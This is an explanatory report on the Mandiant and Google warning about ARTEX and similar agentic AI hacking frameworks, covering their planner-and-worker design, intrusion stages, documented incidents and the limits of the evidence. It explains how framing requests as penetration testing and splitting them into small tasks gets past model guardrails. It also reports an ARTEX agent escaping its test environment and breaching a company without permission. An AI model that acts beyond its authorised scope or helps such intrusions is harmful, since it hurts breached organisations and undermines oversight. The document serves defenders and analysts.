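# Mandiant and Google's warning about ARTEX and other AI hacking frameworks

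## The warning and the terms needed to follow it

On October 30, 2026, Google's incident responders, Mandiant, and its threat analysts, the Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), published *ARTEX and Friends* (2026). The paper warns about intruders who let artificial intelligence do much of the work of a break-in, and it advises defenders on how to respond. Its main claim is that intruders now run highly automated intrusions with the kind of software built for security testing. In that software, large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) choose the steps of an attack and direct other programs to carry them out. The best-known example is ARTEX, which an anonymous developer released for free. The "friends" in the title are similar programs.

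Organisations hire Mandiant after a break-in to find out how the intruder got in and to remove them. Its investigators spent more than 500,000 hours on such cases in 2025, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026). GTIG tracks hacking groups over time and watches for misuse of Google's products, including its Gemini models. Both teams see real attacks firsthand, but Mandiant also sells the help that such a warning makes attractive, so independent confirmation is useful. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which has nothing to sell, provided some a month later. In *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), CISA recommended Google's report and said it had responded to "numerous incidents" of this kind in federal civilian agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure, though it gave no count.

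In September 2026, GTIG analysts wrote that "forward leaning" attackers were starting to move from basic prompting to agentic workflows, that is, from asking a chatbot questions to handing it tasks. By November 16 they were describing a growing practice, and Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) opens with attackers who "increasingly" deploy autonomous frameworks made up of several agents.

### Why a testing tool also suits an intruder

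Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The owner and tester first agree which systems to test, then the tester tries to get in, and the owner fixes whatever let the tester in. Security teams now also use AI platforms for penetration testing, to find weaknesses in their own defences before attackers do, according to TechSpot's *FBI says hackers are using an autonomous AI tool* (2026).

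A testing tool has to do what a real intruder would do, such as find the forgotten server and try the leaked password, or the test will miss the weakness. Permission for the test comes from a contract, which the software cannot check, so somebody without a contract can use the same tool on the same server and get the same result. *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (Zorz, 2026) lists Cobalt Strike and Metasploit as older testing products that attackers have long repurposed, and describes ARTEX as following the same path much faster. ARTEX's developer intended it for "authorized security testing within defined scopes", according to the US Federal Bureau of Investigation's alert *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026).

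An incident in Zorz's article shows how the same software can be used for both an unauthorised break-in and authorised testing. A security researcher was running benchmark tests with ARTEX when the agent got out of its isolated test environment and broke into an internal sales application at WorkOS, a company that provides a platform for software developers. The researcher meant no harm and deleted the customer data the agent had obtained, but nobody at WorkOS had given permission. WorkOS acknowledged its own failings, closed off internet access to its internally developed tools, and soon began using ARTEX to test its internet-facing systems.

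### The stages of an intrusion

Investigators describe a break-in as a series of stages, and much of the evidence on ARTEX makes sense only if you know which stage a claim refers to. The FBI sorted the ARTEX activity it knew of by stage, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques.

The first stage is reconnaissance, in which the intruder learns which servers the target runs, which of them face the internet, and what software is on them. In the FBI's examples, agents used more than 500 requests to search websites for unlisted directories, and checked what each stolen cloud credential would allow them to do. Reconnaissance may be the stage where automation matters most for ordinary organisations. Zorz (2026), in *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*, reports an argument for this by Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems. Skilled intruders used to be scarce,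 so they concentrated on valuable targets, and everyone else faced only generic automated scans. Agents are cheap to run, so they can also search an unremarkable firm's old interfaces and forgotten subdomains. This is Roth's reasoning rather than a measurement, but it fits the FBI's observation that ARTEX is especially good at finding neglected side systems, such as supplier portals and legacy services.

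First access is when the intruder gets in. This often takes little ingenuity. The FBI's list includes leaked passwords, weak administrator passwords, passwords that programmers had left in the code of a web page, and a range of flaws in web applications. The intruder then usually sets up a way to get back in, such as a small program hidden on a web server or a remote-control tool that opens a command-and-control channel, through which the intruder directs the compromised machines.

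Next the intruder looks for privileged access, meaning control of an account or system with administrator powers. Unlike an ordinary employee's account, which gives limited access, an administrator's account can create new users, read stored passwords or switch off protections. According to the FBI, some intruders using ARTEX got from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. That time does not include removing any data. In *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, Cox (2026) reports the FBI as saying that ARTEX can complete an "entire hack" in a few hours, which is more than the three-hour figure supports.

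Lateral movement means going from the first compromised machine to others in the same network. An internet-facing machine seldom holds what the intruder wants, so the intruder maps the inside of the network and tries to reach the servers that do. In the FBI's material, one such survey covered more than 110,000 entries in a directory of users, machines and other objects. Exfiltration, the last stage, means copying data out of the victim's systems. The FBI reported that intruders using ARTEX against South Korean financial institutions took the personal information of about 67,000 people.

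Real intrusions skip stages. Zorz reports Microsoft's finding that attackers had ARTEX search public code for leaked credentials, then used the valid ones to enter cloud accounts and take more keys. An intruder with the right key may have little need to move laterally through an office network.

It is not clear how much of the sequence the software now covers by itself. The FBI writes of automation "from reconnaissance through data exfiltration". *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), by Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the network company Cisco, reports that the group has seen "full automation of the attack chain". But the same post describes autonomous lateral movement, followed by the identification and theft of data, as the likely next development. Its two statements are consistent only if "attack chain" means roughly the part up to the break-in. In its entry for lateral movement, the FBI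 reports only that agents attempted it and that security software on the machines blocked them. Elsewhere in the same alert, though, the FBI describes intruders setting up command and control on internal database servers, which suggests that some did get further in.

### Chatbots, scripts and agents

"AI-powered attack" can refer to at least three arrangements, and they differ in who decides the next step.

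In the simplest case, an intruder asks a chatbot to write a script or explain an error, then does the rest by hand. Joey Chen, a researcher at Cisco Talos, treats such scripting help as the traditional use of generative AI, according to the security company ReversingLabs. He contrasts it with the approach of UAT-10147, a Chinese-speaking criminal group that uses agents to attack government, media, technology and gaming organisations.

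A program can also call a model for one task. Volta is an infostealer, a type of malware that collects passwords and other data from infected machines, and the people behind it use a model to rank their victims by priority. This ranking once needed a person's judgement, but the model does not direct the attack. Cisco Talos treats the ranking as a precursor of frameworks that will find valuable data by themselves.

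In a framework of agents, the model directs the hacking. An agent is a program that gives a large language model a goal and a description of the available tools. The model chooses an action, such as scanning a server. The program runs the scan and returns the output, which the model uses to choose its next action. If a login fails, the model reads the error message and chooses what to do next, so nobody has to step in. GTIG found that one financially motivated intruder used several agents this way to build and launch a large-scale credential theft in less than six hours, according to the news site CyberInsider's report on the September study.

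Some cases involve more than asking a chatbot for help but much less than a purpose-built framework. CyberInsider also describes an intrusion from the second quarter of 2026 in which the attacker compromised an organisation's cloud infrastructure and combined a coding chatbot with a prompt and a set of prepared agent instructions.

An agentic offensive framework is software that directs one or more agents through the stages of a cyberattack or penetration test. In ARTEX, for example, a planner agent divides the operator's objective into tasks for worker agents. CISA defines the class in nearly the same way and names five members: ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and CyberStrikeAI. Its definition refers to "super intelligence (SI) agents", an expression the FBI also uses (Stanton, 2026, *What is ARTEX?*). The FBI's alert lists commercial and open models such as Claude, GPT and DeepSeek as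 "SI" models, so the term should not be read as a claim about machines that surpass human beings.

Those models come from outside, since ARTEX has none of its own. In ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026), Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike compared the model to a car's engine and the framework, which he calls a harness, to the body and wheels. The operator can change the model, which matters for defenders because a stronger one should make the same framework more capable without any change to its design. ABC News adds that people have begun to use "ARTEX" for the entire class of frameworks, so a news story about an ARTEX attack may concern a different one.

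People still pick the targets and supervise the runs, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a summary of the bureau's most recent notice. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have used the tool to speed up work they were already doing, such as reconnaissance and attacks on passwords. The frameworks choose and carry out the individual steps, at a pace the FBI and Google call machine speed. The difficulty for defenders is containment, which means cutting off an intruder by isolating machines, disabling accounts or closing connections. Cisco Talos warns that the frameworks can work too fast for staff to notice an attack, assess it and disrupt it in time.

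### From release to official warning

ARTEX went from first publication to a second FBI notice in a little over four months.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July 26 | A developer using the name Autumn-27 publishes ARTEX on the code-sharing site GitHub | Zorz |
| August | Malicious use begins, at the latest | FBI |
| October 8 | The developer withdraws the code; copies stay in circulation | FBI |
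| October 30 | Mandiant and GTIG publish their report | Google |
| November 13 | The FBI issues an alert about ARTEX | FBI |
| November 30 | CISA issues an alert about agentic offensive frameworks in general | CISA |
| December 5 | The FBI issues a second notice | ThreatRoundup |

The November 13 alert reached far more people than such documents usually do, partly because it happened to coincide with several outages. A Microsoft 365 outage had begun the day before, a fault halted flights across the United States for hours on the day of the alert, and major banks had trouble after the weekend. A post about the alert from the FBI's Dallas office received more than five million views. Stanton found no evidence connecting any of the outages with ARTEX, and officials had not described them as cyberattacks. Networking equipment had caused the halt to flights, and Microsoft attributed its outage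 to a technical issue.

The FBI's second notice extends the warning from ARTEX to the whole class of AI hacking frameworks and adds law enforcement to the list of targets, according to ThreatRoundup. The bureau again did not say how many incidents there had been.

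## How ARTEX works

ARTEX mainly coordinates other software. A language model from another company makes the decisions, ordinary security tools do the scanning and testing, and ARTEX's own code passes work between them and stores the results.

The developer, Autumn-27, wrote ARTEX in the programming language Go and built it on Norma, a code library that the same account publishes. According to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026), Autumn-27 also publishes ScopeSentry, a platform that scans for an organisation's servers, websites and other systems. The FBI observed that ARTEX is very good at finding neglected side systems. Autumn-27's experience with ScopeSentry may help explain this, but this is a guess. ARTEX's documentation also cites Cairn, another framework that CISA names, as a design reference.

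### From one aim to many tasks

The operator gives ARTEX a target and a goal in ordinary language. Cisco Talos describes a design in which a planner agent divides the goal into tasks and worker agents carry them out with security tools. ARTEX records assets, findings and progress in a shared graph, which the agents can consult when choosing what to do next.

An aim such as "find out whether an outsider could read our customer records" is too broad for any security tool to act on, so the planner breaks it into smaller jobs, such as listing the company's web servers or checking what software a login page runs on. A worker then handles the details of one job. This can spare the planner a lot of reading, because one scan may produce thousands of lines of output, of which two or three matter for the plan.

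Cisco Talos reports that frameworks of this kind use the free tools nmap, which finds the services that a machine offers to the network, and nuclei, which checks systems for known weaknesses. Security teams had used both for years before ARTEX appeared. This fits CISA's judgement that the frameworks let attackers work faster and at larger scale but do not change their techniques or the weaknesses they look for.

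Accounts of the hierarchy differ slightly. Cisco Talos describes one planner. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) covers a Chinese espionage group's use of the tool. KIberblick's *ARTEX* (2026), a German summary of that research, describes a lead agent that coordinated planning agents and workers. This is compatible with Talos's account if a large operation needs several planners, or if the group had changed its copy. Trent's *ARTEX at Scale* (2026) adds a human operator who directs the whole hierarchy.

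### What the shared graph makes possible

A graph in this sense is a set of items and the links between them. In a graph of a company's network, the items might be servers, accounts and passwords, and a link might connect a password to the account it opens. KIberblick says ARTEX's graph contains facts, findings and goals, which is close to Cisco Talos's list.

The graph serves as the agents' memory. A language model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so the program around it has to send everything relevant each time. An intrusion or a thorough test can produce far more text than a model can take in at once. If the results are in a graph, the program can look up and send only the parts relevant to the current task. A worker that starts late in the run can use what another worker found at the beginning.

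In a single intrusion, the planning agents alone processed about 1.4 billion input tokens, according to KIberblick. A token is a short piece of text, on average about three quarters of an English word, so this was roughly a billion words. Much of it was probably the same material sent again with each new request.

A shared record also lets agents work in parallel without repeating one another's work. One agent can examine a website while another examines the mail system, and both add their results to the same graph. In the campaign that CrowdStrike investigated, agents tried web applications, cloud services, the staff directory, mail and remote-access systems at the same time. A human team can divide its work this way too, but it needs enough skilled people, and they have to keep telling each other what they have found. The FBI concludes that small groups can now run several intrusion campaigns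 at once on a scale they couldn't manage before.

Failures also go into the record, so the agents can change route. A conventional automated scanner works through a fixed list of checks and then stops. If an ARTEX worker is blocked, the planner can compare the remaining options and send the next worker elsewhere. At one pharmaceutical company, KIberblick reports, the intruders combined a flaw in a sign-on system, which accepted unsigned login messages, with a flaw in how software read incoming documents. They used what they found at each step to reach a cloud service that issues credentials to machines and, eventually, to control an administrator account for the whole enterprise.

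OffSeq's *ARTEX and AI-Powered Red Teaming Tools* (2026) reports that Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, also observed agents that corrected themselves and alternated between thinking and acting. OffSeq's page is partly machine-generated, so it is weaker evidence than the research it summarises. It usefully points out that the agents adapt by reading the responses they get. A server that returns the same uninformative error to every failed attempt gives them little information for adapting.

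The shared record can also spread errors, because other agents may build on a result that one worker misread and stored as fact. For example, a planner might send several workers to look for a database that does not exist, and they would waste effort and generate a lot of traffic before one of them corrected the record.

### An imaginary authorised test

Suppose a furniture retailer hires a penetration tester who uses a framework of this design. The contract covers the retailer's online shop, a portal for its suppliers and the login page for staff mail. The retailer wants to know whether an outsider could read its customers' addresses. This example is much tidier than a real test.

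The tester enters the target and the goal. The graph then holds the retailer's name, the three systems in the contract and the goal, with no connections between them.

The planner's first task is to find the retailer's systems on the internet. A worker scans for them and finds the three in the contract, plus an old server from a loyalty scheme that the retailer ended years ago. The server becomes a new asset in the graph. Because it is outside the contract, the tester pauses the run and calls the retailer. The staff had forgotten about the server and agree in writing to include it.

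Next the planner creates four tasks, one for each system, and four workers start at the same time. They find that the shop's software is up to date and that the mail page requires a code from the employee's phone as well as a password. The supplier portal runs an old version of a program with a known weakness, and the loyalty server shows a list of its stored files to any visitor. The graph now has a finding attached to each asset, and the planner can identify the supplier portal and the loyalty server as the more promising targets.

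It sends one worker to test the weakness in the portal, but a protective filter in front of the portal blocks the attempt. A second worker reads the files on the loyalty server and finds a password that a programmer left in one of them years ago. The failed attempt goes into the graph with the reason it failed, and the password goes in with a link to the file it came from.

The planner now has to change route. It could look for a way around the filter, but the graph also contains a password with no known use and a portal with a login page. The planner creates a task to try the password on the portal. Until then, separate workers had dealt with the two. The login succeeds, and the graph gains one link connecting the password to a portal account and another recording what kind of account it is.

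In the last turn, a worker checks which pages the account can open and finds delivery details for customers' orders. It reads one record as proof, then stops. The planner marks the goal as reached, and the graph now contains a chain from the forgotten server to a customer's address.

The tester can use that chain as the outline of the report, and will recommend switching off the old server, changing the password and limiting what the account can see. Any of these could have stopped this route. The graph also shows which of the retailer's defences worked, including the filter and the phone codes.

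### Models and tools from outside

ARTEX has no language model of its own, so the operator has to connect one. According to the FBI, ARTEX can use Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Kimi. An operator can connect more than one. In the espionage campaign, the group ran most of the work on DeepSeek and paid for a subscription to a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify.

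ARTEX needs a capable large language model, because a weak one will misread error messages and pursue attacks that won't work, however good the software around it is. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) reports alarm among security experts that the program can turn any large language model into a powerful hacking tool, but "any" is too strong.

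ARTEX also comes without a command-and-control system. An intruder who wants to keep access for weeks usually needs one, though a tester who is only checking whether a system can be breached can manage without it. Users can add one through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to outside tools.

Under MCP, a separate program called a tool server gives the model a list of tools, describing what each does and what information it needs. When the model picks a tool, the framework passes the request to the server, which runs the tool and returns the result. Because the format is standard, a framework's developer does not need to know in advance which tools people will connect. An operator can give ARTEX new abilities by adding a compatible server, so two installations may be able to do quite different things.

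Cisco Talos uses this to explain why it has seen several ARTEX installations alongside VShell and AdaptixC2, which control compromised machines remotely, and GoPhish, which sends simulated phishing emails. The FBI also found that intruders who used ARTEX had installed VShell, AdaptixC2 and a third remote-control tool, WISP. The agents could operate such tools through MCP, but finding two programs on one server does not prove that one controls the other. An operator may let ARTEX find the way in and then take over by hand with a familiar remote-control tool.

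### Which models attackers choose

The FBI reports that ARTEX installations controlled by attackers most often used Chinese models, mainly DeepSeek's Flash models. It gives three reasons: the models are capable enough for the work, cost relatively little, and have no "observable guardrails when framed for penetration testing". Guardrails are measures that make a model refuse harmful requests.

Cost matters more for a framework of agents than for a person with a chatbot because the agents process much more text. The 1.4 billion tokens of planning in the intrusion described above would cost $140 with a model priced at ten cents per million input tokens, and $4,200 with one priced at three dollars. These prices are only illustrative, and many providers discount recently processed text, but the difference explains why someone who attacks dozens of organisations would look for a cheap model that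 is just good enough.

The lack of guardrails is partly due to the nature of penetration testing, since neither the testing software nor the model's provider can usually check that there is a contract authorising the test. ARTEX may make misuse even harder to recognise because its planner breaks the aim into small tasks. For example, a request to list the services on a server is routine for a system administrator, and only someone who sees the whole run, including its target and aim, can tell that the request is part of a break-in.

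If a model refuses anyway, the operator can switch to another, so strict safeguards at one provider do not stop ARTEX from working as long as a capable model with weaker safeguards is available. Strict safeguards may still help, because an intruder who has to use a less capable model will probably fail more often. How much they help depends on how much more capable the best model that refuses is than the best one that complies. The popularity of the Flash models suggests that intruders find models that comply adequate for many targets.

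Misuse is also harder to stop when a developer releases a model for download, because an operator can run it on private or rented machines, where the developer can't see the requests or cut off access. A provider that runs the model on its own servers can at least look for suspicious patterns across many requests and ban the customer.

An incident in November 2026 shows that intruders also use American models, and that using a hosted model can leave traceable evidence. Researchers at the security company JFrog found an ARTEX agent that had published malicious files on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), the files contained a program for stealing passwords and keys. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the machine where it was made and sent that machine's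 secrets to Hugging Face. These secrets showed that the agent was running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and included its API key, the code that identifies a customer's account to a service. A provider can use such a key to find the account and shut it down.

Whatever safeguards applied to GPT-5.4 on that account did not prevent the attempt. This is only one case, and it does not contradict the FBI's broader finding about Chinese models.

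That finding has limits. The FBI cites outside research for it and gives no percentages. Analysts could examine only the installations they could find and get into, and those may belong disproportionately to careless operators. DeepSeek's lead may also reflect who uses ARTEX. Cisco Talos attributes most ARTEX activity to financially motivated criminals and to groups with links to China, and a Chinese group may use a Chinese model because it is familiar and easy to pay for. If so, stricter safeguards would affect many current ARTEX users if DeepSeek adopted them, but few if American companies did.

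### What the code can and cannot show

Autumn-27 published ARTEX under an open-source licence, so analysts could read its code to see how the planner hands tasks to workers, what the graph stores, which models the program can connect to, and whether it includes a command-and-control system.

YAC News reports that ReversingLabs sorted 184 compiled samples (copies converted from source code into a form a computer can run) into 11 families of forks, or independently altered copies, built on the same core. The basic architecture described here should therefore apply to those copies too, even where someone has changed the name or added features.

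An analyst can largely predict what ordinary malware will do on a victim's machine by reading its code carefully. This is much less true of ARTEX, because its code sends a description of the situation to a model, and the model's reply determines the next step. An analyst who has read every line may still not know whether the planner will find a forgotten server or stop too early at a locked login page.

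Analysts also can't tell from code how often attacks succeed, because that depends on the targets, many of which have filters, alert staff or no useful weakness. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, the agent built a working password stealer, but the first machine it stole from was the agent's own, and JFrog found no sign that it had collected anything from a real victim before Hugging Face disabled the files.

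ARTEX's code also reveals little about how much a person does during an attack. Cisco Talos writes that ARTEX needs relatively little input once a task has begun, and the FBI writes of minimal human interaction after the operator has set the objective. The design allows this, but records of actual use show more involvement. According to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026), the espionage group's ARTEX server intermittently exposed its files to the internet, and CrowdStrike recovered transcripts of the agents' work from it. The transcripts contained instructions in Chinese, labelled as human input. At one point the operator told the agents to find Windows computers without CrowdStrike's security software and concentrate on those, KIberblick reports.

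A person made this strategic decision, and the agents then did the searching. Such transcripts are better evidence than code of how intruders divide work between people and software, but these came from one server and one group. Bot Mutiny notes that neither CrowdStrike's report nor the press coverage cited confirmation from a government or a victim.

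## What Mandiant and Google saw in intrusions

Incident responders can supply some of what ARTEX's code leaves out, because they reconstruct attacks on real organisations from the victims' own records.

Google's ARTEX report opens with recent cases in which attackers used agentic frameworks for "highly-automated intrusions". Google presents it mainly as guidance for organisations that may face such an intrusion. The opening does not establish that Mandiant handled every case. Zorz notes that CrowdStrike had published a case of its own about three weeks earlier, the breach of a South Korean finance company.

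The introduction also refers to a GTIG report of September 8, *From Prompting to Autonomy*, and GTIG published another on November 16. The September report describes in some detail how an attacker and a group of agents divided the work in one intrusion.

### The six-hour credential theft

In the second quarter of 2026, an intruder who was probably after money used AI agents to steal thousands of credentials, such as passwords and access keys, in less than six hours. This is the same case in which the attacker combined a coding chatbot with a prompt and prepared instructions.

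According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the intruder first broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure, the computers and storage it rents over the internet, and then assembled the framework. ITPro's *‘We can assume that all threat actors are using AI’* opens by saying that agents also carried out the initial break-in, but later gives the same order as SiliconANGLE. A person therefore probably got in before the agents started work.

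The framework had few parts besides the chatbot and its prompt. The agents' prepared instructions included playbooks, which are written procedures, on how to scan for vulnerable systems and collect credentials from them.

The agents then ran the scans. During a large scan, programs often crash or websites block the address that the requests come from. ITPro reports that the agents fixed such errors and changed addresses when necessary, without human help. A person using ordinary tools would have had to read the error messages and restart the failed parts, and would have lost hours if the scan had stopped overnight.

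All this traffic came from the hacked organisation's cloud. It appeared to the companies receiving it to come from a legitimate business, which made it harder to distinguish from normal activity. The hacked organisation probably also paid for the computing.

The thousands of stolen credentials belonged to third parties, so the damage went far beyond the organisation Mandiant was investigating. The published accounts do not include how many of the credentials still worked or what the intruder did with them.

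ITPro says that the intruder planned, built and carried out the campaign in six hours. But the playbooks were "preconfigured", and somebody may have spent days writing and testing them beforehand. If so, the first attack took longer than six hours, and the next one would take six with the same playbooks. The six-hour figure is still the relevant one for defenders, because they can only respond once the attack is under way.

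CyberInsider reports that GTIG's researchers were struck by how quickly the agents combined known hacking techniques and how little help they needed. The researchers saw nothing new in the techniques themselves. ITPro adds that the framework let the intruder work at a scale usually associated with larger groups with more resources.

ARTEX played no part in this intrusion, since its developer did not publish it until July 26. The intruder had to assemble a framework from general-purpose parts and write instructions for it. ARTEX includes a planner, a set of workers and a shared record of findings, and from late July anyone could download it for free. The case shows that agents could already do this kind of work in the spring, and it gives some idea of how much preparation ARTEX saves.

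### What else GTIG reported in September

GTIG also found a server that an attacker had left exposed to the internet. It ran a platform called Recon, and its folders held instructions for agents, a file of accumulated knowledge, notes on vulnerability research and a store of memory. According to CyberInsider, Recon later appeared as a finished dashboard that could organise more than 23,800 stolen secrets and check which were valid. The accounts of the six-hour case don't describe this step, although CyberInsider treats that case and Recon as separate discoveries.

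A server like this is good evidence of what an attacker has built but weaker evidence of what happened to the victims, because a list of 23,800 secrets does not show how many organisations they came from or whether agents collected all of them.

GTIG did not call any of this fully autonomous hacking, but press accounts differ on what it said it had not seen. SiliconANGLE reports that GTIG had not seen fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets. CyberInsider reports the narrower claim that GTIG had not seen pipelines that autonomously find and exploit zero-days from start to finish. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the software's maker has a fix for it, and finding one is among the hardest tasks in hacking.

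If SiliconANGLE's version is right, the six-hour operation was not fully autonomous, presumably because a person broke in and wrote the instructions. CyberInsider's narrower version leaves open whether agents had already carried out simpler attacks without help. It is safer to rely on because it identifies a specific ability that GTIG had not seen, whereas "fully autonomous" could mean many things.

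One project shows that some capable attackers were still far from having their own framework. An espionage group with suspected links to China used Gemini to design one that would scan a target's network and identify what was running on it. The group tried to build it but failed, and Google disabled the accounts and other resources involved. A few months later, ARTEX was already working and offered much more.

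Google could watch that attempt because the group used Google's model. It can see much less of UNC6508, another group with suspected links to China, which has spent years attacking academic, medical and military research institutions. GTIG suspects that UNC6508 ran downloadable models inside cloud systems it had broken into, where no AI company would receive the prompts. If experienced attackers prefer this arrangement, Google's records of Gemini misuse will mostly cover less careful attackers.

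Mandiant also worked on several extortion cases in the second quarter. The attackers took prompts, program code and AI models from North American and European healthcare, media and technology firms. In one case, they demanded money from a healthcare company and threatened to publish its drug research and a model it had built. The cases show that extortion groups now consider a company's AI work worth stealing. The thefts happened before ARTEX was released, and SiliconANGLE's account does not mention agents carrying them out.

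TeamPCP, a criminal group that takes up much of the September report, steals programmers' credentials by hiding malicious code in software they download, including tools for building AI systems. It then sells what it has stolen or works with ransomware and extortion groups, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026). In May, Google had reported forensic data from attacks of this type, in which intruders tried to use compromised AI software to reach the wider network. AI is mainly the target in these attacks, so they are not evidence that agents can run an intrusion.

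In a statement on the September findings, GTIG's chief analyst, John Hultquist, said that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". That assumption covers even minor uses, such as correcting the spelling in a phishing email. Hultquist also predicted that criminals will turn to attacks that are too fast for defenders to respond to.

### The November threshold

GTIG used much stronger language on November 16. According to the title of Google's report, agentic activity had crossed "a significant threshold". GTIG's researchers wrote that hackers' use of AI "has reached a critical inflection point", as Geller reported in *Agentic AI frameworks push hacking threat to ‘inflection point,’ Google warns* (2026). Geller attributes the change to the growing capabilities of open-source penetration-testing frameworks.

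The evidence reported in the press coverage consists of examples. The coverage doesn't include the kind of measurement that the word "threshold" suggests, such as the share of intrusions in which agents did most of the work.

Several attackers used ready-made frameworks. Shaw (2026), in *Google Threat Intelligence Group spots 404 Media abuse of agentic tools*, lists ARTEX, Cairn, CyberStrikeAI and PentAGI. The headline is garbled, since 404 Media is a news site that covered the subject and had nothing to do with the abuse, so the article needs checking against others. Cox links the same four names to Google. Geller also describes a campaign against aerospace organisations in which the attackers used Cairn.

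Attackers also learn about software flaws from patches, the updates that fix them. By comparing a program before and after a patch, an attacker can identify the flaw and then attack organisations that have not yet installed the update. This used to take a specialist a lot of time. Shaw reports that attackers now automate the comparison with language models and agentic frameworks, and that this lets them attack internet-facing servers on a large scale without human intervention.

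That is compatible with what GTIG said about zero-days in September. A patch shows an attacker roughly where to look, which makes the flaw much easier to find than one nobody has discovered. But "without human intervention" is a stronger claim than any in the accounts of the six-hour case, and Shaw's article doesn't name an attacker or victim for it. Shaw ends by asking which incidents show the abuse most clearly and how far it has spread.

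GTIG also reported that criminals are profiting from LLMjacking, or hijacking other people's access to AI models. Mandiant had seen a similar case in April, when an attacker used an exposed access token to rent powerful processors at the victim's expense. An attacker who steals computing power or model access doesn't have to pay for the model tokens that a framework uses. Cheap models are popular among ARTEX users, which suggests that most of them still pay for their tokens.

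The clearest change between September and November is where the software came from. In the September accounts, one attacker improvised a framework and an espionage group failed to build one. In November, several attackers were using frameworks that other people had written and published. This supports the idea of a threshold if the threshold means that many more intruders can now use agents. It is much weaker evidence that the agents' attacks have become harder to stop.

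The November report should not count as independent confirmation of the ARTEX report. Aurora Blum and David Mainor worked on both, and the November summary links to the October report where it mentions frameworks. Google's three reports are best read as one team's developing view of the same stream of cases.

### How investigators can tell that an agent was at work

CyberInsider reports that GTIG based its September findings on Mandiant's investigations, its own tracking of attackers, and activity detected by Google's platforms. Mandiant's investigations are the closest of these to the victims. Investigators can examine logs of what each account did and when, along with any files the intruder left behind.

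A log does not record who or what decided on an action. A login looks the same whether a person typed the password, a script submitted it or an AI agent chose it from a list, so investigators have to infer an agent's involvement from other evidence.

Speed alone is weak evidence that an attacker used AI, though it is the most obvious clue. If the six-hour operation collected 3,000 credentials, it averaged more than eight a minute, far too fast for someone working by hand. But an ordinary script could work even faster, and attackers have used scripts for decades.

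How an intruder responds to errors is more informative. A script usually stops or repeats the same request when it meets an error its programmer didn't expect, while a person understands the error but needs a few minutes to write a correction. If the logs contain many unusual errors, each followed within seconds by a correction that fits it, the intruder is unlikely to be a script or a person.

Investigators have stronger evidence of AI use when they recover the instructions, because a file that describes an AI model's role and how to handle a failed scan has no use in an intrusion without a model to read it. The framework in the six-hour case ran inside the victim's cloud, which may be how Google learned of the prompt and the playbooks. Recon's exposed folders provided the same kind of evidence. Instructions only show what the attacker wanted the agents to do, so investigators still need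 the logs to establish what happened.

Attackers occasionally confirm that they used AI. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a ransomware attacker who said during negotiations that agentic frameworks and leading AI models had done the work. Someone demanding a ransom has reasons to sound formidable, so such a statement is useful mainly when the logs support it.

### Which victims end up in the evidence

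Mandiant sees only the organisations that hire it. Suppose a criminal sends agents against 1,000 companies and gets into 20 of them. Twelve notice, and five of those call Mandiant. Its investigators can study those five intrusions in great detail, but they won't know about the 980 companies where the agents failed or the eight that still have an undetected intruder. They therefore can't work out that the agents succeed in one attack out of fifty.

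Mandiant's cases leave out failed attacks, which makes agents look more effective than they are, and intrusions that nobody noticed, which makes attacks look rarer. According to Zorz, attackers who use these frameworks tend to give up stealth for speed, so their victims may be more likely to notice an intrusion than the victims of spies who move slowly and quietly. If so, agents would account for a larger share of Mandiant's cases than of all intrusions.

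By November, even victims that noticed an attack and sought help could have trouble finding an investigator. Hogg reported in *Cyberattack responders are booked up as agentic AI attacks surge* (2026) that Greg Davison spent a weekend taking calls from companies hit by AI-enabled attacks, and that the incident response firms Davison turned to were full. When investigators have to turn clients away, the cases they take probably come disproportionately from large organisations that pay in advance for priority. Small firms may then be missing from the evidence just as cheap agents make them more attractive targets.

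Mandiant and Google also stand to gain business from a shortage of investigators. The page with the ARTEX report invites readers to contact Mandiant, and the page with the November report offers a demonstration of Google's threat intelligence service. Shaw reports that Google also used the November findings to present two of its security products, Google AI Threat Defense and BeyondZero, as ways to respond at machine speed. *Agentic attacks, critical flaws fuel demand for incident response* (Jones, 2026) cites a warning from researchers at Palo Alto Networks, a competitor that also sells incident response, that security teams will need structural changes to cope with the workload. Because these companies have similar incentives, their agreement is weaker confirmation than CISA's.

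None of this makes the six-hour case doubtful, because a commercial motive is more likely to affect the choice of examples and words such as "threshold" than the contents of a log. Mandiant has also played down AI when its investigations found other causes. Its *M-Trends* report on the investigations of 2025 acknowledged that attackers were adopting language models but emphasized the human and systemic failures that let intruders in. Google went against its own interests in one respect when it told customers that a suspected espionage group had tried to build a hacking framework with Gemini.

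## PentAGI, Cairn and the list of 18 offensive AI packages

Besides ARTEX, Mandiant and GTIG had seen the open-source frameworks PentAGI and Cairn in real intrusions since late August 2026, according to RuntimeWire, which published a list of offensive AI packages on November 9. Late August is only a month after ARTEX's release, so intruders seem to have tried several frameworks at about the same time.

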